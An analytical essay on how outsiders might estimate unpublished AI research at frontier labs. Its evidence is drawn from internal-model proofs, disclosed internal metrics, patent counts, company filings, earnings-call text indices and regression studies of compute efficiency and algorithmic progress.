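Mathematics offers a useful test because a lab can publish a result in full without releasing the system that found it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

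An internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). The paper gives faster algorithms for two standard problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many computer scientists had assumed that no substantially faster algorithms existed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof before publishing it.

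Anyone can now check these theorems, but the proofs contain nothing about the models' architecture, training data or reward design. Readers don't need that information to check a proof, which is correct or incorrect regardless of who or what wrote it. In an experimental science, readers would have more reason to ask how an undisclosed system reached its conclusions.

A publication database would probably file both results under mathematics or theoretical computer science, so they wouldn't increase a count of AI papers. If Alman and Vassilevska Williams list only their universities as employers, fractional counting would give the universities full credit for the second paper and Anthropic none. Work by an unpublished company model would then appear as growth in academic research.

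Both sides of the argument about internal models can cite these proofs. The labs had systems with abilities the public couldn't use, as Delaney and Acharya would expect. But the public learned about those abilities before it could use the models, which fits Shlegeris's view that insiders know less than one might think. Companies also choose which successes to announce, so published proofs set only a lower limit on what their internal models can do.

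### Internal measures that labs have disclosed

Labs also measure their own progress, and in 2026 some began to publish the results. In October, Google DeepMind disclosed that its internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

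Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Economists have tried to infer this kind of information from papers. An internal index tracks the company's results directly, whether or not anyone writes them up, but outsiders have to trust the company's choice of tests and can't recalculate the trend without the underlying scores.

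The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

The two statements can both be true. If progress gets harder as technology improves, AI systems could add a lot of research effort without making the index rise faster. The company may also release models more often without improving them more quickly. But the statements were also made to different audiences. The October finding was part of a risk assessment, in which rapid acceleration would be a warning sign, while an executive giving an interview about new products has reason to emphasise progress.

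OpenAI has disclosed more about research effort. Before June 2026, its AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, compared with the $100,000 salary assumed for a human researcher in the GATE model. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

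Counting an agent's day of work as equal to a researcher's would overstate this effort. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone.

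In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its measures of research output include lines of code, experiments and an "OpenAI ECI", presumably a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Outside evaluators can only partly check such figures. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models, which leave out models the labs have not yet released.

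OpenAI argues that the law should require frontier labs to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For now, OpenAI decides what it publishes, and says it will weigh openness against "the need to protect security and proprietary information".

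## Patents, blog posts and company filings as substitutes for papers

A lab that publishes few papers still leaves other public records. It may apply for patents, post findings on its website, or release code and model weights. If it wants to sell shares to the public, it must also report how much it spends. Analysts can use these records to supplement paper counts, but the records are also incomplete, and some results missing from papers don't appear in any of them.

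### Patents and the 18-month delay

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. In exchange, the owner has to publish a description of how the invention works. Companies often seek patents on one invention in several countries, so analysts usually count patent families, which group all the applications for the same invention.

Patent offices normally keep a new application secret for 18 months. In the United States, an applicant that doesn't seek protection abroad can ask for secrecy until the office grants the patent. If the applicant abandons the application before then, the public never sees it. Loeb & Loeb's *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest official figures, warns that the delay probably makes recent counts too low.

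In *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted 37,808 new patent families on generative AI in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The largest owner is SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecoms group that doesn't train any of the leading models. SoftBank filed nearly all of its 2,985 families in 2023, but they became public in 2025, so dating the work by publication would place it two years too late. These families account for most of the rise in Japan's total, from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025.

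The delay also distorts which subjects look most active. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, WIPO found 881 new patent families on large language models and 2,370 on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older technique used mainly for images. In 2025, it found more than 14,100 on language models and 5,245 on GANs. The yearly number for GANs had more than doubled since 2023, even though WIPO no longer considers them to be at the technological forefront.

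### Patent counts for the frontier labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns more generative AI patents than any other American company, with 1,083 families published between 2014 and 2025. OpenAI had 35 filings in total by late 2025, according to WIPO. *Inventing AI* (2026), by the patent-data company IFI Claims, gives yearly figures for AI as a whole and also covers Anthropic. The table shows these figures alongside Strauss and colleagues' paper counts and Stanford HAI's counts of notable models.

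| Company | Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | AI patent applications worldwide, 2025 | AI patent applications in the US, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 969 | 1,672 | 671 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 35 | 27 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Google has about 15 times as many papers as OpenAI and 48 times as many patent applications. Compared with Anthropic, it has 16 times as many papers and 209 times as many patent applications. Replacing papers with patents would therefore understate the two smaller labs even more, although OpenAI released more notable models in 2025 than Google did.

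The 2025 counts in the table are probably counts of applications that became public that year. If so, they mostly cover inventions from between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported IFI's figures on 28 July 2026, when most applications first filed after January 2025 would still have been secret, so a count of applications filed in 2025 would be incomplete.

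Patent counts also depend heavily on how the search defines AI. WIPO found more than 435,000 AI patent families in 2025 and classed 8.7% of them as generative AI. IFI found about 210,000 applications and classed 23% as generative AI. Families should be fewer than applications, so the two definitions must be very different. Trends can differ too. IFI found that AI patenting in the United States had levelled off in the past couple of years, while WIPO found that American generative AI patent families rose from 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025.

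Most patent families are also poor evidence of an important invention. Only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 appeared in two or more jurisdictions, which WIPO treats as a sign that the applicant expects commercial value. The number of these international families rose by 71% between 2023 and 2025, while the total number of families grew much faster. This is partly because Chinese applicants, who account for most of the world's filings, usually file only at home. Applicants may also extend newer families to other countries later.

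### Why labs keep training methods secret

A company that sues for patent infringement has to show that the other side used its invention. This is practical for a feature that customers can see, such as a way of editing text with a model. It is much harder for a training method, because a rival filters its data and designs its rewards inside its own data centres, and the finished model rarely contains clear evidence of how the rival did it. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but the patent owner first needs plausible grounds for a case.

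A patent on a training method would disclose the method to every competitor and give the lab a right it could seldom enforce. The lab can instead keep the method as a trade secret, which the law protects as long as the lab takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade secret law gives no protection against a competitor that finds the same method independently, which is a serious weakness in a field where several labs run similar experiments. However, a lab may need only a few months' lead.

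WIPO found that OpenAI's patents mostly cover product features, such as code generation, image generation and text editing, and that few if any cover the basic design of its models. WIPO takes this as a sign that OpenAI still relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Exceptions include an OpenAI application on a system that uses chain-of-thought reasoning and an Anthropic application on training agents to automate tasks, both cited by IFI. Still, a lab that withholds a method from a paper because competitors could copy it has the same reason to leave it out of a patent.

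The number of patents a company holds also reflects its legal strategy. Lily Iacurci of IFI, quoted in Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, says some companies build large portfolios, while others hold a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively. Its count rose from fewer than five to 35 in about two years, probably more because its legal strategy changed than because its inventions increased at that rate.

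IFI found no patents for DeepSeek or for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. DeepSeek published the equations behind its latest architecture, while Musk has long preferred open source and trade secrets, and once said that "patents are for the weak." A company with no patents may therefore be very open about its research or disclose very little.

### Google's transformer patent

Google both published and patented the transformer, which is unusual for a central invention. It filed its first application on 23 May 2017 and put the paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, on arXiv on 12 June. The patent application became public in November 2018, and the US patent office granted the patent in October 2019.

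Google's patent application for the transformer became public 17 months after the paper that introduced it. By then, OpenAI had built GPT-1 on the design, and Google had released BERT, another influential language model. A historian who relied on patents would therefore have found the transformer only after its first major uses. A count of patent families would also give the transformer the same weight as a minor chatbot feature.

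The patent didn't keep the invention for Google either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta built their main products on transformers, and for years Google didn't sue them over it. A company can patent an idea and still publish it quickly, as Google did, because filing early protects its claim. But outsiders could learn little from the patent that wasn't already in the paper. Patents would be most useful for studying secrecy if labs used them to disclose methods left out of papers, but the difficulty of enforcing patents discourages this.

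### When papers and patents move apart

Evidence from other industries shows that a company's papers and patents can follow different trends for decades. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, examines large American companies between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists published less over time in a range of industries. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, while the value they placed on its patents stayed stable.

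The three economists concluded that large companies still wanted inventions but had become less willing to do the science behind them. They attributed the fall in papers mainly to a drop in the amount of scientific research (R in the formula P = s × R), and thought changes in publishing habits (s, the disclosure share) were unlikely to be the main cause.

A lab that publishes fewer papers may be doing less research rather than hiding its results. Google DeepMind's move towards products could in principle be another case of this. Patents can't settle the question, because they stayed valuable in the earlier period even as corporate science declined. Research spending is better evidence, because a company that was abandoning research would normally spend less on it, and the frontier labs are spending far more.

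### Blog posts, code and weights

Publication databases collect most of their records from publishers, preprint servers and registries that give each paper a permanent identifier. A page on a company's website usually has no such identifier and may not list its authors, their employers or its references in a form that software can read. The company can also edit or delete the page. These databases usually leave out code and model weights for the same reasons.

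Some of the missing items are important. OpenAI published the papers introducing GPT-1 (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) on its own website, not on arXiv. Anthropic publishes much of its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in an online series called the Transformer Circuits Thread. One article in the series, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), broke down the activity inside a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, into as many as 34 million features, many of which were active when the model processed a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The article is longer than most conference papers and reports many separate experiments.

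A post can also matter a great deal without explaining much. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI showed that o1 solved more competition mathematics problems with more compute, both during training and while answering. The charts gave no compute figures, and the post didn't describe the training method in detail. But other labs learned from it that the approach worked. Several had their own reasoning models within months, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, and some used several times less training compute.

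A researcher could count these outputs with some manual work. The labs' research pages list posts, and the Internet Archive can help date them and recover deleted ones. GitHub and Hugging Face show when a company uploaded code or weights. The researcher would then remove product announcements and match each remaining item to any paper on the same work. Finally, two people could independently list the new findings in each item and compare their lists.

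The last step is necessary because one post isn't equivalent to one paper. Suppose a lab publishes 100 posts in a year. Fifty announce products, 30 summarise papers already in the databases, and 20 report findings published nowhere else. If each of those 20 posts is equivalent to one paper, adding all 100 to the lab's paper count would add five times too many. But if the 20 posts contain 60 findings that would normally each fill a paper, adding only 20 would be too few.

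Code and weights are even harder to count. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several of the programs it used to train and run its models, including one that manages communication between chips. A program like that can take months of engineering, while another repository may hold a script that someone wrote in an afternoon. A developer may release one model in several sizes and file formats, and users then upload modified copies, so the number of files on Hugging Face is a better guide to a model's popularity than to how much research went into it.

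Blog posts are faster to publish than papers and patents, because a lab can post a result the day it finishes writing it up. Adding posts to a paper count also corrects the undercount when a lab moves its publications from journals to its own website. But counting posts adds only results that were already public, so it can't reveal a method the lab never disclosed.

### Research spending in company filings

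Companies that sell shares to the public must report their finances, and investors can sue them over false figures, so filings are more reliable than most of what labs say about themselves. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, on 26 October 2026.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development (R&D) spending for the same period at $9.74 billion, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer. These amounts overlap, so they can't be added. R&D spending normally includes researchers' pay and the chips used for experiments and training. The compute figure includes those chips too, along with the ones used to answer customers'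 questions.

Spending on compute is growing faster than anything in the publication record. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), went public in January 2026 and gave a more detailed breakdown of their costs. Epoch AI compared these with an estimate of Anthropic's 2025 costs, which it based on press reports of Anthropic's own projections. The percentages are shares of total costs.

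| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Zhipu, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for R&D | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | Included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| **Total costs** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
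| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff, and Zhipu spent two and a half times as much. A count of authors or employees would miss the larger part of their research effort. Both companies also used much more compute for experiments than for the final training runs of their models, according to Epoch AI. Databases of training compute usually cover only those final runs, so they omit most of the compute used to find the methods.

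By a rough estimate, Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 ran at no less than 2.8 times its 2025 rate. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, so its R&D spending was at most $7 billion, even if all of the $2.9 billion went on research. The $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026 is equivalent to $19.5 billion a year. Part of the increase may come from the rising value of shares given to staff, which companies normally include in R&D costs, and the 2025 figures are less reliable than those in a filing. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs publish little because they do little research.

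### Why spending measures effort

Spending measures how hard a lab tried, not how much it learned. A failed experiment costs as much as a successful one of the same size. If two labs each spend $100 million to discover the same method, they have spent $200 million on one discovery. Spending also rises when chips become more expensive, even if the lab runs no extra experiments.

Labs vary widely in how much progress they get from a given effort. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its first major reasoning model, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for o1. R1 came out four months after o1, so DeepSeek already knew that reasoning models worked. A lab can also train its models on a stronger model's outputs and get part of the benefit of research that someone else paid for. In both cases, the follower's model will be better than one would expect from its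 spending.

Economists still need measures of effort to estimate the returns to research, and company filings could provide a better measure than author counts, but economists might use the wrong line of the accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, for example, gives returns of exactly one. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year but research effort grew fourfold, like Anthropic's total compute spending, the returns would be ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. But that total includes compute for customers, and Anthropic's revenue has also grown very quickly. The calculation should include only the compute that Anthropic uses for research.

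A large company's accounts may also not show how much a single lab spends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the computing power of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other AI products. Google's total R&D spending would be even less helpful for estimating the lab's resources, since it also covers work on phones, maps and self-driving cars.

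Staff numbers are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a public dataset of staff numbers, revenue, funding and compute spending, but outside estimates of OpenAI's headcount have differed by about a factor of two since the end of 2023. Even an accurate total would not show how many employees do research and how many sell or support products.

Filings can report results within months, but only after a company decides to go public. Anthropic filed its results up to June 2026 in late October. Outsiders had to rely mostly on press reports for the years before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and describes the automation of AI research as its core business plan. These are evidence of how much research Anthropic plans to do, though some of that compute will go to customers.

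### An index that compares earnings calls with papers

Text from companies could reveal research that doesn't appear in their financial accounts. Paul Soto's *Research in Commotion* (2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, measures how closely companies' discussions with investors resemble leading research. The resulting AIR Index (short for AI R&D) covers 4,589 listed companies.

Soto took transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results and answer analysts' questions. A language model turned each response into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Soto did the same for the abstracts of the 100 most-cited computer science papers of each year, then averaged the vectors for the papers of the previous three years. The index for a company in a given quarter is

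AIR = (1/R) × [cos(v₁, p) + cos(v₂, p) + … + cos(v_R, p)]

where R is the number of responses in the call, v₁ to v_R are their vectors, and p is the average vector for the papers. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a higher score means that the call sounded more like recent research.

The index measures more than the use of fashionable words. Companies with higher scores had higher stock-market values relative to their assets, even after Soto controlled for how often they said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". After a sharp rise in the index, capital spending grew faster for about a year. Soto found no significant effect on productivity or employment. High-scoring examples include a 2019 call in which Nvidia discussed the language models BERT and GPT-2.

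The index compares companies with published papers, so it has the same gap as the publication record. Suppose frontier AI research consists of two equally important, unrelated topics, and labs publish on only one of them. The true research vector is (1, 1), but the vector for the papers is (1, 0). A company that discusses only the published topic on its call gets a perfect score of 1, while a company that discusses both equally gets 0.71. If the index used the true vector, the two scores would be reversed.

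Real vectors have more dimensions and AI research topics overlap, so the error would usually be smaller. It would grow if labs moved more of their best work out of the published literature. Soto also drew the papers from all of computer science, not just AI, and selected them by their citations as of October 2024, which gave recent papers little time to collect any. OpenAI and Anthropic held no public earnings calls in the period the index covers, so neither has a score. The index is more useful for studying how AI research spreads to other companies than for measuring progress at the frontier labs.

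### What companies write about AI in securities filings

Counting how often companies mention AI would avoid the comparison with papers, but it can be misleading in other ways. Abdullah Karasan's *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) examined 33,064 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2025, all from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 stock index at some point in that period. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI.

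Karasan used a small language model to identify passages that described AI in use. Each passage had to name the company or one of its units, the technology and its application, and state that the system was already in service, not just planned. For example, a passage saying that a company used machine learning to route customers' requests would count. A manual review of 1,000 passages then corrected the estimates for the model's errors.

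Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about actual AI use became 3.3 times as common per 100 company filings, while all AI passages became 6.3 times as common. The share of AI passages that described actual use therefore fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. About 89% of the increase in AI passages came from those that didn't describe current use, mostly general or unclear statements. Treating every mention of AI as evidence of use would have overstated the growth in reported use by a factor of nearly two.

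The fall doesn't seem to depend on the mix of companies or documents. It was 13.39 percentage points when Karasan held the mix of sectors and filing types constant, and 11.29 points in annual reports alone. The classification is less certain, because an AI-assisted review changed at least one label on 68 of the first 200 human-checked passages, and Karasan's margins of error don't include mistakes in the final labels. The keyword search may also have missed some discussions of AI.

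The study is about how companies use AI, not how much research they do. A retailer that installs a chatbot counts as an AI user even if another company did all the research behind it. If a company describes a promising training method that it is still testing, the passage counts as one that doesn't report actual use. Even a perfect version of this measure could therefore rise or fall without any change in AI research.

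## Statistical estimates of unpublished advances from released models

A lab that keeps its methods secret still reveals something about them when it releases a model. Suppose other models' scores suggest that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025 would answer 50% of the questions on a test correctly, but one such model answers 70%. Something besides compute and the general progress of the field must have helped, such as a better architecture, cleaner data or practice on similar questions. With enough models, a statistician can estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with compute, release date and developer, and look for unpublished advances in the remaining variation.

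Estimates based on released models don't exclude a result just because nobody wrote it up. But they require each model's training compute, which the labs that publish least about their methods usually withhold too.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They then converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), because a model that already scores 90% has little room to improve. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 88% has log-odds of 2. The fitted equation is

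ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

Compute is estimated with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The company effect measures how much better a developer's models do than small developers' models with the same compute and date. The model effect is the part of a model's performance that compute, period and company don't explain.

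An effect in log-odds means little by itself, so Mertens and colleagues convert it to a compute-equivalent gain, M:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Models released from July 2024 have a period effect of 0.692 relative to those released before October 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer using the typical methods of the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period. The same calculation for Microsoft's company effect of 1.407 gives 10^1.78, or about 60.

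The 7.5-fold gain was uneven. The effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress after that period. This may be because the sample excludes reasoning models, which drove much of the later progress, and consists mostly of variants of other models. Of the 809 models, 770 come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models and derive from 211 base models.

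Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across the sample, company effects for 14% and model effects for 47%. Model effects are large even within one company. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. A single model that scores higher than predicted is therefore weak evidence of a secret method.

### Company effects and secrecy

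Mertens and colleagues call the company effect "secret sauce". The table gives the effects for eight developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors as if the compute coefficient were known exactly.

| Developer | Company effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
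| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 | 0.6 to 8 |

The two companies with the most "secret sauce" are not especially secretive. Microsoft, for example, has published papers describing how it trained Phi, a series of small open-weight models, largely on synthetic data. A stronger model writes this data, and the formula for Phi's training compute doesn't count the compute for that model. In Epoch AI's older example of this effect, DistilBERT, a model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Microsoft's factor of 60 could therefore come mostly from a published method and some uncounted compute.

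A developer can also raise its company effect by training on material that resembles the test, which improves a model's MMLU-Pro scores more than its performance on other work.

The estimates for the most important labs are too imprecise to be useful. The best estimate for OpenAI is that it used compute ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the data are consistent with anything from a fifth as efficiently to 550 times as efficiently. Most of this uncertainty probably comes from the compute coefficient, which has a standard error of 0.192. If a lab's models have 1,000 times the compute of a typical small developer's, an error of that size shifts their predicted log-odds by 3 × 0.192, or 0.58, which is most of OpenAI's standard error of 0.692.

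The ranking changes when the comparison includes only large models. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on 61 models from major developers with above-median compute. The top three were xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which disclose little about their training. OpenAI's company effect was 0.241 higher than Microsoft's. The compute coefficient in this sample was 0.467, so the difference is equivalent to using about 3.3 times as much compute. The three labs may lead because they have valuable secrets, or because outsiders have underestimated their compute.

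### Guessed compute at the frontier

The compute figures for the large closed models are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took them from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates parameter counts and training tokens, because they knew of no other source, and they acknowledge the uncertainty. Only 16 of the 809 models depend on these guesses, but those 16 include some of the most important models.

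One is GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period. The best in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the regression divides the improvement between them as follows:

| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** |

From this kind of breakdown, Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that proprietary methods matter more for making small models efficient. The conclusion is plausible, but GPT-4.5 is a poor test of it. A model effect of −1.3 would mean that GPT-4.5 used compute about 40 times less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but the guess of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP may also have been far too high. If the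 guess was ten times too high and the coefficients stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model effect would shrink to −0.5.

The starting point also exaggerates the role of compute. Llama 2 70B was not the leading model of its day. Epoch AI scores it at about 114 on its Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released four months earlier. Compute grew 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. At the usual growth rate for notable models, 4.1-fold a year, it would have grown about tenfold.

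As a check, Mertens and colleagues removed the 16 models whose compute was guessed. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best late model, and compute was still the largest source of improvement, at 1.5. But the table for this check probably contains an error, because its components add up to 1.2 while the two scores imply a change of 1.8. The check also excludes the models whose secrets would be most useful to measure.

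The study leaves out ten reasoning models because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they use while answering. These include o1, one of the best-documented cases of secret methods. When the ten models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

### Secrets that several labs share

The company effect would be an incomplete measure of secrecy even with perfect data, because an unpublished advance can raise any term in the equation.

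| Unpublished advance | Where most of it appears |
|---|---|
| One company has used it throughout the period | Its company effect |
| One company discovers it partway through | Model effects, and part of the company effect |
| Every developer discovers it at about the same time | Shared progress |
| Only the largest labs discover it | The company effects of all those labs |
| It lets a lab train reliably on more chips | Compute |

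If every developer privately found a way to filter data that halved the compute needed for a given score, the period effect would rise by 0.789 × log₁₀(2), or 0.24, and no company effect would change. An analyst might assume that this shared progress came from the open literature. Compute-optimal scaling may have been a partial example, if Shlegeris is right that several labs knew of it before DeepMind's paper.

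Unpublished engineering can also look like extra compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) notes that labs must work hard to keep their chips busy as clusters grow. A reader's comment on the post lists the share of theoretical chip speed that large training runs achieved: 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The two Llama runs used more than twice as many chips as PaLM's. Without years of optimisation, the share would presumably have fallen further, yet in a regression this work adds nothing to the company effect because it appears only as a larger training run.

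### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Another approach is to estimate total algorithmic progress and subtract the part that known methods explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the most widely used estimate of the total in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted an equation to hundreds of language models and found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

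In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference. Better activation functions, normalisation and optimisers each reduced the compute by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but combining the changes in one model gave only 7.9-fold. Adding up the gains reported in individual papers would therefore exaggerate how much of total progress the literature explains.

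Two advances improved efficiency much more at larger scales. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. The second was the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, which corrected earlier advice from OpenAI. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute on small models but more and more as models grew.

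Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the compute of 2023. Because efficiency gains multiply, the shares in the table use logarithms.

| Source | Efficiency gain | Share of the 22,000-fold gain, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 59% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 13% |
| Smaller innovations | 2.6× | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 19% |

The explained part is about 3,360×. The transformer, which Google published in 2017, and the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, account for 88% of it in log terms. Yet the two would barely affect a simple count of papers.

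The remaining 6.5-fold gain, about a fifth of the total on a log scale, is a rough ceiling on the contribution of unpublished work. The true figure could be much smaller, because the gap also includes published advances that the experiments didn't cover. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to 3× for better datasets and 1.68× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, but consider them too uncertain to include. Together, these would account for a factor of 5, leaving only 1.3×, or less than 3% of the log gain.

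Errors in the extrapolation could move the ceiling in either direction. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. Extending the LSTM results to 2023 means multiplying the compute by about 100,000. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents 25% smaller or larger would change the explained gain to 485× or 35,860×. The lower figure would leave 38% of the log gain unexplained, while the higher one would exceed the total gain.

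A small unexplained share would be weak evidence about secrecy today. Both studies stop in 2023, the year OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods and Google DeepMind began to restrict publication. Labs had described most of the leading models of the preceding decade in some detail. The sample is also skewed towards openly documented models, since Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could use a model only if they knew its size, amount of training data and loss.

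### Whitfill's correction

The 22,000× estimate may itself be wrong. The equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which leaves no room for one lab to have a secret advantage. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. In a simplified version with only training data as an input, the equation is

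ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀)

L is the loss, D is the amount of data, Y − Y₀ is the number of years since a starting date, and B is a constant. The coefficient β measures how much extra data helps, and β_year measures how much the loss falls each year for a fixed amount of data. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β.

Now suppose some labs have better methods than others. A lab with excellent methods may train on less data, because it can beat its competitors without scaling up. The sample then contains good models trained on little data and mediocre models trained on a lot, so extra data looks less useful than it is. The estimate of β is too low, and dividing by it makes progress look too fast. The bias reverses if the labs with the best methods also have the most data, perhaps because the same skilled engineers produce both.

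Whitfill measured the effect in simulated data where true progress was 45% a year. A correlation of −0.5 between hidden quality and the amount of data raised the estimate to 93%, while +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody outside the labs knows.

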